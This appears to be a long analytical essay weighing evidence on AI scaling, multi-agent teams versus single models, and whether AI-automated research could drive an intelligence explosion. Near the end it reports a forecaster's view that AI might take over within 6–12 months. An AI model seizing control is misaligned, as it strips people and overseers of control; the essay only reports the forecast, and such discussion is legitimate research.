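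Fu's reply answers a deadline of one or two years well, but developers can use the slack he describes only once. Even perfect use of the chips would multiply compute by five, which is one year's growth at the recent rate. Dettmers's claim about chips has a different weakness, since progress would slow by only 13% if chips stopped improving altogether, as long as budgets kept growing and algorithms kept improving. Chips also haven't reached their physical limit, which one estimate puts at about 200 times the energy efficiency of current processors. At 1.4-fold a year, efficiency would take more than 15 years to reach that limit, so engineering and cost are likely to slow improvement before physics does.

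### Slower growth from 2027

Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027, partly because developers can't keep expanding reinforcement learning as fast as they have. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees with him that when a model can solve a task by thinking for longer, paying for more inference often seems cheaper than paying for more reinforcement learning. But it also says that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning, and that developers have probably made this training much more efficient since o1 and o3. The fall in the cost of matching o3 also suggests that high inference costs need not last. A new ability that is too expensive for everyday work at first may become affordable within a year or two.

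Even if Ord is right, a slowdown in spending is not a limit on capability. At b = 10, ten increments take 8.5 years if effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If training budgets stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would still increase effective compute 4.3-fold a year, and the same ten increments would take 16 years. If only algorithms improved, they would take 21 years. That 21-year estimate is probably optimistic, because researchers need compute to test their ideas and some of the savings from better algorithms appear only at larger scales. But it could be too pessimistic if AI speeds up the search for better algorithms.

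## What experiments with many agents found

Cheaper inference lets people run more copies of a system, but more copies are useful only if they can do what a better system would do. Researchers have tested this by giving the same tasks to a single language model and to teams of them. The results depend heavily on how much compute the single model gets. A team of five agents that talks for two rounds makes at least ten model calls, and many experimenters have compared such teams with a model that made only one call. If the team does better, the extra compute may be the whole reason.

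*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) averages the results of a 2025 experiment by Choi and colleagues over 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark. A single run of one model got 67.0% of the answers right, a debate among five agents got 71.5%, and a majority vote among the five agents' first answers, before any discussion, got 74.7%. The debate therefore scored 4.5 percentage points higher than a single run but 3.2 points lower than the vote, which took less computation.

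Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives a formula for the number of independent samples that use as many tokens as a debate. With K agents and T rounds, it is

KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

where r is the share of one sample's tokens that belong to the answer and not the prompt. The second term counts the tokens that agents spend reading one another's messages. For five agents and two rounds, the total is 10 + 20r. If answers and prompts are equally long, a fair opponent for the debate is a vote among 20 samples.

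### Repeated attempts and the need for a checker

Copies that work alone don't have to read one another's messages. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts at problems in mathematics and programming, and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt each and 56% with 250, a gain of about five percentage points for each doubling of attempts. The best single-attempt system of the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fixed 43%.

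The budgets in that comparison were far from equal. At $0.0072 per attempt, 250 attempts cost $1.80 per fault, which would have paid for 13 attempts by GPT-4o or ten by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Brown and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which all three models used the same software tools:

| Model | Attempts per fault | Faults fixed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
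| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

Here the weaker model won on a smaller budget. But it was not much weaker, since it fixed 15.9% of the faults with a single attempt.

The researchers also compared Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters at equal inference compute. Each attempt by the larger model took nearly nine times as much computation. The smaller model had higher coverage on three sets of mathematics problems, but the larger one almost always did better on competitive programming. Plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts, the coverage curves for models from the same family had similar shapes but were shifted sideways. A better model in the family therefore needs fewer attempts to reach the same coverage, by a roughly constant factor, which developers can weigh against the extra computation each attempt takes.

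With 10,000 attempts, coverage of the programming problems rose from 0.02% to 7.1% for Gemma-2B, a model with two billion parameters. None of the eight models in the Pythia family solved any of them in the same number of attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

A computer could test every answer to the programming problems, but no such test was available for a set of mathematical word problems. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model found the right answer to 82.9% of these problems within 100 attempts and to 98.4% within 10,000, but one answer still had to be chosen from all the attempts. The researchers tried majority votes and models trained to score answers. With the method that improved most, the share of problems answered correctly rose from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range, which took a hundred times as much compute.

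A majority vote picks the most common answer, so it fails whenever the model makes one mistake more often than it gets the answer right. More attempts make that failure more certain. The gains on software faults also depended on good tests, which developers would often have to write before using the method on new work.

### Voting on a million small steps

Voting is much more effective when each copy is nearly always right. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues demonstrated this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. When earlier researchers asked reasoning models to write out whole solutions, the models usually succeeded with five or six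 disks but failed completely with more.

Meyerson and colleagues built MAKER, a system that gives every move to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers. Each copy receives the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. MAKER discards answers that are too long or badly formatted, because these tend to be wrong. For each move, it keeps sampling answers until one is three votes ahead of every other. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

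The arithmetic shows why a lead of three votes is enough. Suppose each copy is right 99.9% of the time. Without voting, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶. If a correct answer with probability p competes with a single wrong one, the chance that the wrong answer gets k votes ahead first is approximately

((1 − p)/p)ᵏ

With p = 99.9% and k = 3, this is about one in a billion, so the chance of completing the whole puzzle is about 99.9%.

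Dividing the task this finely also changes how its cost grows. In their model, the cost of a task with s steps is roughly proportional to

s × ln s / p^(m−1)

where m is the number of steps each copy takes before a vote. With m = 1, a task twice as long costs only slightly more than twice as much. If each copy had to take 1,000 steps before a vote, the cost would be about 2.7 times as high, and with 10,000 steps it would be about 22,000 times as high, because such long answers would almost never be entirely correct. This is the clearest experimental support for the claim that many cheap systems can escape an exponential cost.

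The puzzle suits the method unusually well. The prompt contains a strategy that always works, and the only other information a copy needs is the current position and the last move. The copies also made nearly independent mistakes. When the researchers ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on a sample of 10,000 steps, it never got the same step wrong in both runs. Even so, one step in the full run took 18 rounds before an answer won.

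Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one, and tested only the first. They report promising early results from a version that divides up long multiplications by itself, but they don't know how many important problems can be broken into steps that a model usually gets right.

The experiment shows that good organisation can make a weak model reliable, which is valuable. It doesn't establish what the researchers call a "multi-agent advantage", meaning that the group solved a problem that no single-agent system can. The single models had to produce every move in one answer, while MAKER made more than three million calls. Neither setup included tools, and a short program solves the puzzle easily, as the researchers acknowledge. The experiment also doesn't show that the group could do anything a stronger model in the same arrangement could not.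 A stronger model could have done the individual steps. Of the models the researchers tried, the reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest mistakes per step, and they chose GPT-4.1 mini because it was cheaper.

### Discussion at equal cost

Agents in a debate can correct one another, which copies working alone can't do, but debate has helped less than its supporters expected. In an audit of nine studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi extracted results for 516 arrangements of agents. On average, the teams were 3.2 percentage points less accurate than a single answer, and 4.2 points less accurate than a single model that could take several samples or use a similar budget. Teams did worse on average than these stronger baselines in eight of the studies and better in the ninth, which the audit classes separately. In 53 of 123 comparisons where a team had beaten a single answer, the team had no advantage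 once the single model could take several samples.

He found no benefit even where agents had information to share. In his own experiment with an open model, each agent saw only part of the evidence needed to answer a multiple-choice question. Debate did better than voting on a smaller budget, but worse than a control in which the messages didn't match the question, and worse than guessing at random among the four answers. On ordinary exam questions, debate scored 1.5 points lower than voting with the same number of tokens.

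Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested three families of models on questions that require connecting several facts, and limited the number of tokens the models could use for thinking. When the limits were equal, a single agent did as well as a team or better. They expected teams to become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of a long text, or when the team has more compute.

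One possible reason, from information theory, is that if every agent reads the same prompt, their messages can't contain information about the answer that the prompt lacks. Debate may still help, because a second model may notice something in the prompt that the first overlooked. But a single model could also use the tokens that debate would take to check the prompt again.

Agents can also talk one another out of the right answer. Suppose a round of discussion persuades 30% of the agents who are wrong to switch to the right answer, and 10% of those who are right to switch to a wrong one. A group that starts 60% right will rise to 66%, but a group that starts 90% right will fall to 84%. At these rates, discussion helps only groups that start below 75%. The rates are invented, and in a real debate they would depend on how many agents already agree, but the example shows how discussion could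 help weak models and harm strong ones.

### Teams on longer tasks

Exam questions are a poor test of teamwork because there is little work to divide. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) used six benchmarks in which agents search the web, edit files or otherwise act over many steps. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, in 260 configurations. Some teams had a coordinator that assigned and checked the work, some debated as equals, and some combined a coordinator with debate. In other teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. All systems had the same prompts, tools and limit on total iterations, so a single agent could take more rounds than each member of a team.

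| Benchmark | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Team working separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 31.9% | 21% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | 56% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 44.4% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 17.0% |

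In financial analysis, one agent could read news about regulation while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. A single agent had to do these one after another and ran out of rounds before it had looked widely enough. In PlanCraft, a single agent could build a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stones and crafting the wall. Teams assigned separate agents to look up the recipe and to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and these extra steps used up the budget.

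The budgets may not have been equal. Kim and colleagues say they matched reasoning tokens, but they also report that a team with a coordinator had almost the same success rate as a single agent and less than a third as many successes per token. That implies the team used about three times as many tokens. If so, the losses on planning look even worse, and some of the gain in financial analysis may have come from extra compute.

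Their best-known figures are estimates that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose agents worked separately and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. These figures come from an analysis of the agents' transcripts and measure the extra work that failures caused. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Checking did help, since agents working alone left out facts they had already established in 16–25% of cases, compared with 8.3% for teams with a coordinator.

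The most robust pattern was that extra agents helped less when a single agent already did well, and they tended to lower performance once a single agent completed more than about 45% of the tasks. So as models improve, teams may stop being worth their cost on today's tasks while becoming useful on harder ones. The threshold is only a rough guide, because agents that debated as equals did slightly better than a single agent at office work, even though the single agent already completed 62.9% of those tasks. The results for software faults and command-line work also came from just 20 tasks each, so the result for each configuration is uncertain by about 20 percentage points.

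Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a larger gain on work that divides easily. A team of Claude Sonnet 4 agents led by Claude Opus 4 beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's own test of research questions. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answer, while the single agent searched through them slowly and failed.

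Anthropic doesn't report a comparison at equal compute. By its estimates, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team about 15 times as many, so the team uses nearly four times as many as the single agent. On a related test of web research, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Extra tokens might not have helped the single agent as much, though, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Several agents can each read a different part of the material and pass on a summary. This advantage matches the exception that Tran and Kiela expected for long texts, and is a good reason to use a team even when one model is just as intelligent.

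Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling the older model's token budget did. Anthropic also warned that teams of agents were poorly suited to work with many dependencies, including most programming.

Experiments have so far used small teams. Kim and colleagues tested up to nine agents, and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. They estimate that the number of turns grows as the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so ten agents would need about 157 turns where one needs seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications each used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams, coordination took up more of the work. Token use measures efficiency, so this result doesn't show whether eight agents write better software than one.

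### Two applied cases without controls

Larger projects show more about what teams of agents can do, but not about why they succeed. In May 2026, *AI co-mathematician* described a Google system for mathematical research that runs several lines of investigation in parallel and has agents review one another's work. Epoch AI tested it on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult problems, and entered the problems itself so that the developers never saw them. The system solved 23 of 48, or 48%, compared with 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it runs on. It solved three problems that no system had solved in earlier evaluations, and missed two that others had solved.

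The blind test makes the score credible, but its cause is unclear. The system had extra tools as well as extra agents, and nobody gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same compute for repeated attempts. All the agents also used the same strong model. The result suggests that better organisation and more compute can help a model perform much better than it does alone, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

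*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) describes how the programmer Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, 64 copies of Claude, in four groups of 16, translated 535,496 lines of code in about two days. Each change went through two reviews designed to find faults. Claude then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors that prevented the program from compiling, or roughly one for every 335 lines.

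The new version seems to work. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, found the names of 563 of its source files in his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and concluded that the new version was running on millions of devices. However, Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. Nobody tried the same translation with one agent.

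Translating code is also close to an ideal job for a team. The old code specifies what each part of the new program should do, agents can work on different files at once, and a compiler catches many of the mistakes. Designing Bun would have been much harder to divide. The 64 agents mainly saved time, because one copy of Claude could presumably have translated the files one by one.

### Weaker models against a stronger one

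Very few experiments directly test whether many weaker systems can replace a much stronger one. Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in 13 teams on the web research benchmark. Compared with teams made up entirely of the strong model, mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower when they had a coordinator and two points higher when they debated as equals. In all three companies' model families, strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one. With Anthropic's models, strong workers under a weak coordinator also beat a team of only strong models, by 42% to 32%.

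The five attempts by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct remain the best example of a weaker model beating stronger ones for less money. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had only one attempt each and were perhaps at most one generation ahead. None of these experiments shows a group of weaker models solving a problem that a much stronger model could not solve with the same budget and tools.

The experiments support some ways of using copies of a model. Repeated attempts work when a computer can check the answers, voting works on steps that each copy usually gets right, and dividing the work helps when the parts are separate or the material is too long for one model to read. The evidence for discussion among agents with the same information is much weaker.

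The experiments are also tiny compared with the million copies that someone might buy for the price of a much better system. The largest communicating team in the controlled tests had nine agents. Gemma-2B made 10,000 attempts, which is closer to a million, but they took only about as much computation as 290 attempts by a 70-billion-parameter model. On the same programming problems, the larger of the two Llama models was almost always the better use of compute.

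## What AI research done by AI shows so far

The team experiments gave agents problems that someone had already defined. AI companies now use AI for their own research, so their records offer some evidence on whether the feedback outpaces the rising difficulty of improvement. In the research equation, self-improvement on fixed hardware speeds up only if λ exceeds β, meaning that better AI adds to research faster than improvements become harder to find. Economists have decades of data on how quickly discoveries get harder for people to make, but the data on what AI contributes go back only a year or two, and most of them come from the companies.

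### How the cost of discovery has risen

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists measured research productivity, the rate of improvement that a given amount of research produces. One of their main examples is Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years. Thorstad cites their finding that productivity in semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Manufacturers kept up the pace only by putting far more people and money into research. Thorstad gives similar figures for other fields. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields slowed by 15%.

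In these examples the research effort required grows exponentially, but for chips the factor b is small. Over those 43 years, effort rose 18-fold while capacity doubled about 21.5 times, a three-millionfold increase, so each doubling took about 14% more effort than the last (18^(1/21.5) ≈ 1.14). If chips had done the research, and twice the capacity had meant twice the research, the effort available would have doubled each time while the effort required rose by only 14%. But people did the research, and better chips made them only somewhat more productive. Falling research productivity shows how much more effort each advance takes, but not whether the advance adds enough research capacity to supply that effort.

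François Chollet reached a stronger conclusion in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that exponentially growing effort in science produces only linear progress, even though science already uses its own results to make further discoveries. Princeton CITP applies a similar pattern to machines that design machines. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it reaches about T log T after time T. Going from 1,000 units of time to 2,000 then multiplies intelligence by 2.2, compared with 2 under linear growth. Progress never stalls in this model, but it is far from an explosion.

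Chollet had also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky argued that we don't face all possible problems. In our world, a coin that has landed heads a thousand times is likely to land heads again, so a method that learns from experience does better than guessing. Human intelligence works on an enormous range of real-world problems, and a machine's might work on more.

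His example of Go has more to do with the speed of progress. Human players learn from many past games and from stronger opponents, but AlphaGo Zero surpassed them after three days of playing against itself. So a machine doesn't have to be limited by how fast people accumulate knowledge. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, whereas an AI researcher may have to train a large model to find out whether an idea works. Chollet's claim also depends on how one measures scientific progress, and there is no agreed scale for that.

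Thorstad argues more broadly that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim that needs much better evidence than its supporters have given. He doesn't argue that it is physically impossible. Besides the rising difficulty of discovery, he points to bottlenecks, physical limits, and evidence that intelligence grows more slowly than computing capacity. For example, the number of transistors in the best chips has grown about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers have become 33 million times more intelligent.

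Thorstad also warns against extending a trend indefinitely. A 1960 model projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but the United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. This is a good reason not to take an asymptote literally, but 11 billion is nearly seven times the population of 1900, and the growth changed the world long before it slowed. Thorstad is disputing that AI will become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person, so an acceleration that stopped well short of that could still matter a great deal.

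He responds to the suggestion that AI researchers might escape diminishing returns by saying that the difficulty lies in the problems, whoever works on them. He is right about β. But β has to be compared with how quickly research capacity grows, which does depend on who does the work, because AI systems, unlike people, can be copied.

### Estimates for AI software

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reduces the question to one number, r, which is how many times software doubles in capacity each time cumulative research effort doubles. In the research equation, r is the ratio λ/β, so progress speeds up if r is above 1. (Ord uses the same letter for an exponent, so his values of r mean something different.)

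Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. The same hardware can then run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, two researchers need three months to write the next six, and four researchers then need four and a half months to write the next 18. Progress slows down even though the workforce keeps growing. If each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after eight months.

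The following table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Effort per doubling, relative to the last | Time per doubling, relative to the last | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ×4 | ×2 | more than 8-fold in a year |
| 0.7 | ×2.7 | ×1.35 | more than 30-fold in a year |
| 1 | ×2 | ×1 | 4,096-fold in a year |
| 1.4 | ×1.6 | ×0.82 | infinite after 5.6 months |
| 2 | ×1.4 | ×0.71 | infinite after 3.4 months |

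The effort per doubling rises in every row, and even the slowing cases begin with a very productive year.

Forethought's evidence comes mainly from Epoch, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. Epoch's central estimate of r was 1.4 for computer vision (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve satisfiability problems. Forethought made a rougher estimate for algorithms in general. Their efficiency improved by a median of 28% a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7%, which gives an r of 4.

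Forethought then raised its estimate to a range of about 1 to 4 to allow for better use of finished models and for entirely new abilities. Finally, it cut the range to between 0.5 and 2, because all these gains came while researchers had more computing power every year. Both adjustments are largely guesses. Forethought considers an explosion "at least decently likely" if hardware stays constant and nobody intervenes, but its final range is evenly balanced around 1, from half that value to double it.

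### When researchers wait for machines

The last adjustment represents a shortage of experiments, which might stop self-improvement. An AI company could run a million copies of a good researcher and still have too few chips to test their ideas. Whether this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, for example by better choosing and designing the ones the company can run. If σ is below 1, most of the extra researchers would be waiting for results.

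*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It looks at how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. The first version of its model gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean compute and researchers replace each other easily. The second gives −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

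The two versions differ in what they assume researchers need. The first counts raw computing power, which became much cheaper. Companies bought so much more of it that salaries fell as a share of their spending, as one would expect if computers can stand in for people. The second counts the experiments a company could run at nearly the scale of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to a salary. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as one would expect if companies can't do without them.

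The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. Under that assumption, the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch later estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if it were the same every year, but nobody knows whether it was.

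If σ is above 1, the outcome depends on λ and β as before. If σ is below 1, software progress can explode on fixed hardware only if each discovery makes the next one easier to find. In that case, human researchers could cause an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

Forethought suggests ways around the compute bottleneck. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, so researchers may not need many large experiments. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size. This doesn't help if researchers use the same algorithms to build larger models and every useful experiment has to grow with them.

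The gains from better algorithms may depend on having more compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate the extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A and T are both 100, C is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 without more compute leaves C at 10,000, because the better algorithms make no difference without larger training runs. Cunningham and his colleagues add that researchers may have found algorithms of this kind only because they expected compute to keep growing, and might have looked for different ones if it had stopped.

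### How to recognise a losing loop

AI could write more code every month, take charge of more projects and use a larger share of a company's chips even if rising costs were outweighing the gains from the feedback loop. Capability would then rise no faster than before, and the company would have to keep adding people and machines just to maintain its pace. In the example of the papers, the number of AI researchers doubled each time whether progress was speeding up or slowing down, and only the time between doublings differed.

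The best test would therefore be whether progress speeds up while staff and computing power stay constant, which is how Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration. No leading AI company has held both constant long enough to find out, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence.

### What AI companies report

Some of that evidence suggests a losing loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as cited by Cunningham and colleagues, reports that the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Yet the best models were still improving by about 15 points a year on Epoch's public Capabilities Index. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and some of the benefit may not have reached released models yet. Even so, if AI were mostly offsetting research costs that were rising anyway, one would expect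 more code without a clear change in how fast public models improve.

Anthropic also said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The company measured this itself, using its own models to rate the work, and notes that people still supervise the work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI.

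These two findings are compatible, because the work AI can't do limits the benefit from the work it can. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a formula for this limit. If AI can do a share α of research tasks alone and people must do the rest, unlimited compute multiplies research capacity by at most

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, and is below 1.

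| Share of tasks AI can do alone | Largest gain if σ = 0 | Largest gain if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |

The first row overstates Claude's role in one respect, because it treats leading a project under supervision as doing it alone. But the formula leaves out any help that AI gives people with the remaining 74%. In the table, going from 90% to 99% multiplies the limit by at least ten, so slow progress at 26% is weak evidence about what will happen when people have only a few tasks left.

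AI has improved fastest at the parts of research that are easiest to check. Anthropic points to CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. The company also compared Claude's decisions about how to proceed in AI research with those of its researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

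The evidence on more open-ended research is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Si and colleagues in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones. They also cite Trehan and Chopra (2026), who found weaknesses in both research taste and execution across four attempts at autonomous research. In the AI companies' own system cards, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they seldom solve complex debugging problems.

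### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues combined such evidence into an estimate of the whole loop. They assume that the efficiency of algorithms and research effort, measured in both people and machines, have each tripled every year. A tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to Epoch's index. So the loop could keep going without more people or machines if each extra point made AI useful enough to raise research effort by about 15%, which would roughly triple it over seven points.

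Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much each point has added to productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% per point. At that rate, seven points would multiply research effort by only 1.9, when it needs to triple. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

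The true figure may be well below 9%. Anthropic's employees reported the fourfold gain about their own work, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey put the gain at 1.4- to 2-fold, which would be only 2–4% per point over the same range. Faster engineering also speeds up research by a smaller factor, because engineering is only part of research.

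Other uncertainties could reverse the conclusion. The 9% is an average, and the latest points may have added much more than the first. If productivity had doubled over the last four points alone, each would have added 19%, above the threshold. The threshold could also be wrong. By one newer estimate, algorithms improve tenfold a year. If research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the 9% average exceeds it. But research effort may have grown faster too. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort and efficiency both grew tenfold a year, the threshold would be back at 15%.

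An acceleration might also be brief or narrow. Suppose a training run spends half its compute on each of two processes, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, the run would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the part that AI can't improve uses most of the compute. They also think AI may accelerate first at tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and improve more slowly at everything else.

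Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical. He calculated in September 2026 that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he says better data could change his mind. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a loop that weak would mean those 16 points had made AI research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's reasons: OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, further gains will take exponentially more money and compute, and he saw no sign yet of faster progress.

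Noahpinion also describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more than the last, which they think makes an explosion less likely. Rising costs are evidence against an explosion, but the cost per unit also rises in every row of Forethought's table, so rising costs alone can't settle the question. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reached a similar view from different evidence. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much. But he noted that the price of compute might be rising, as one would expect if algorithms were improving quickly compared with the supply of chips.

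### Newer evidence of faster progress

The strongest evidence on the other side is METR's report on Anthropic, whose internal index has risen almost twice as fast since October 2025 as it did before. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI was adding about 0.7 years of progress, at the old rate, every year. METR is independent of Anthropic, but outsiders can't check the company's index or the data behind it.

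Woodhouse reports in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pace of progress could be double that of 2024–2025, which is more than its system card found. He concludes that the company has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. But a single doubling is not an explosion, and because Anthropic was also adding staff and compute throughout this period, it doesn't show that the loop could sustain itself. Even if the loop couldn't, progress could still jump like this when AI first became useful, then slow as the easiest improvements ran out. A self-sustaining loop would speed progress up again, and would need less added staff and compute each time.

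Naam and METR may disagree partly because they studied different companies. Naam's data came mainly from OpenAI and Google, and he says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic hadn't published comparable detail. OpenAI and Google have since made more confident statements. The Random Archivist's post *2027* reports that in October Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (recursive self-improvement). The same post says that in November OpenAI rated a newer model, Astra 6.2, High for AI self-improvement. These are the companies' own judgements, and neither includes a measurement of how much faster research has become.

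Many forecasters brought their predictions forward after METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi describes one of these predictions, by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thought progress would soon become very rapid and that AI might take over within 6–12 months. Zvi gives slightly less than a 50% chance that AI will be able to do all AI research by the end of 2027. He also complains that people are overreacting to a few points on Anthropic's graph. Because these forecasts draw on the same report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

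Cunningham and colleagues list what companies could publish to reduce the uncertainty, including how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and machines, and what share of technical advances AI produces. A company could also give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power to see whether extra AI researchers speed up the work or have to wait for computing power. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.
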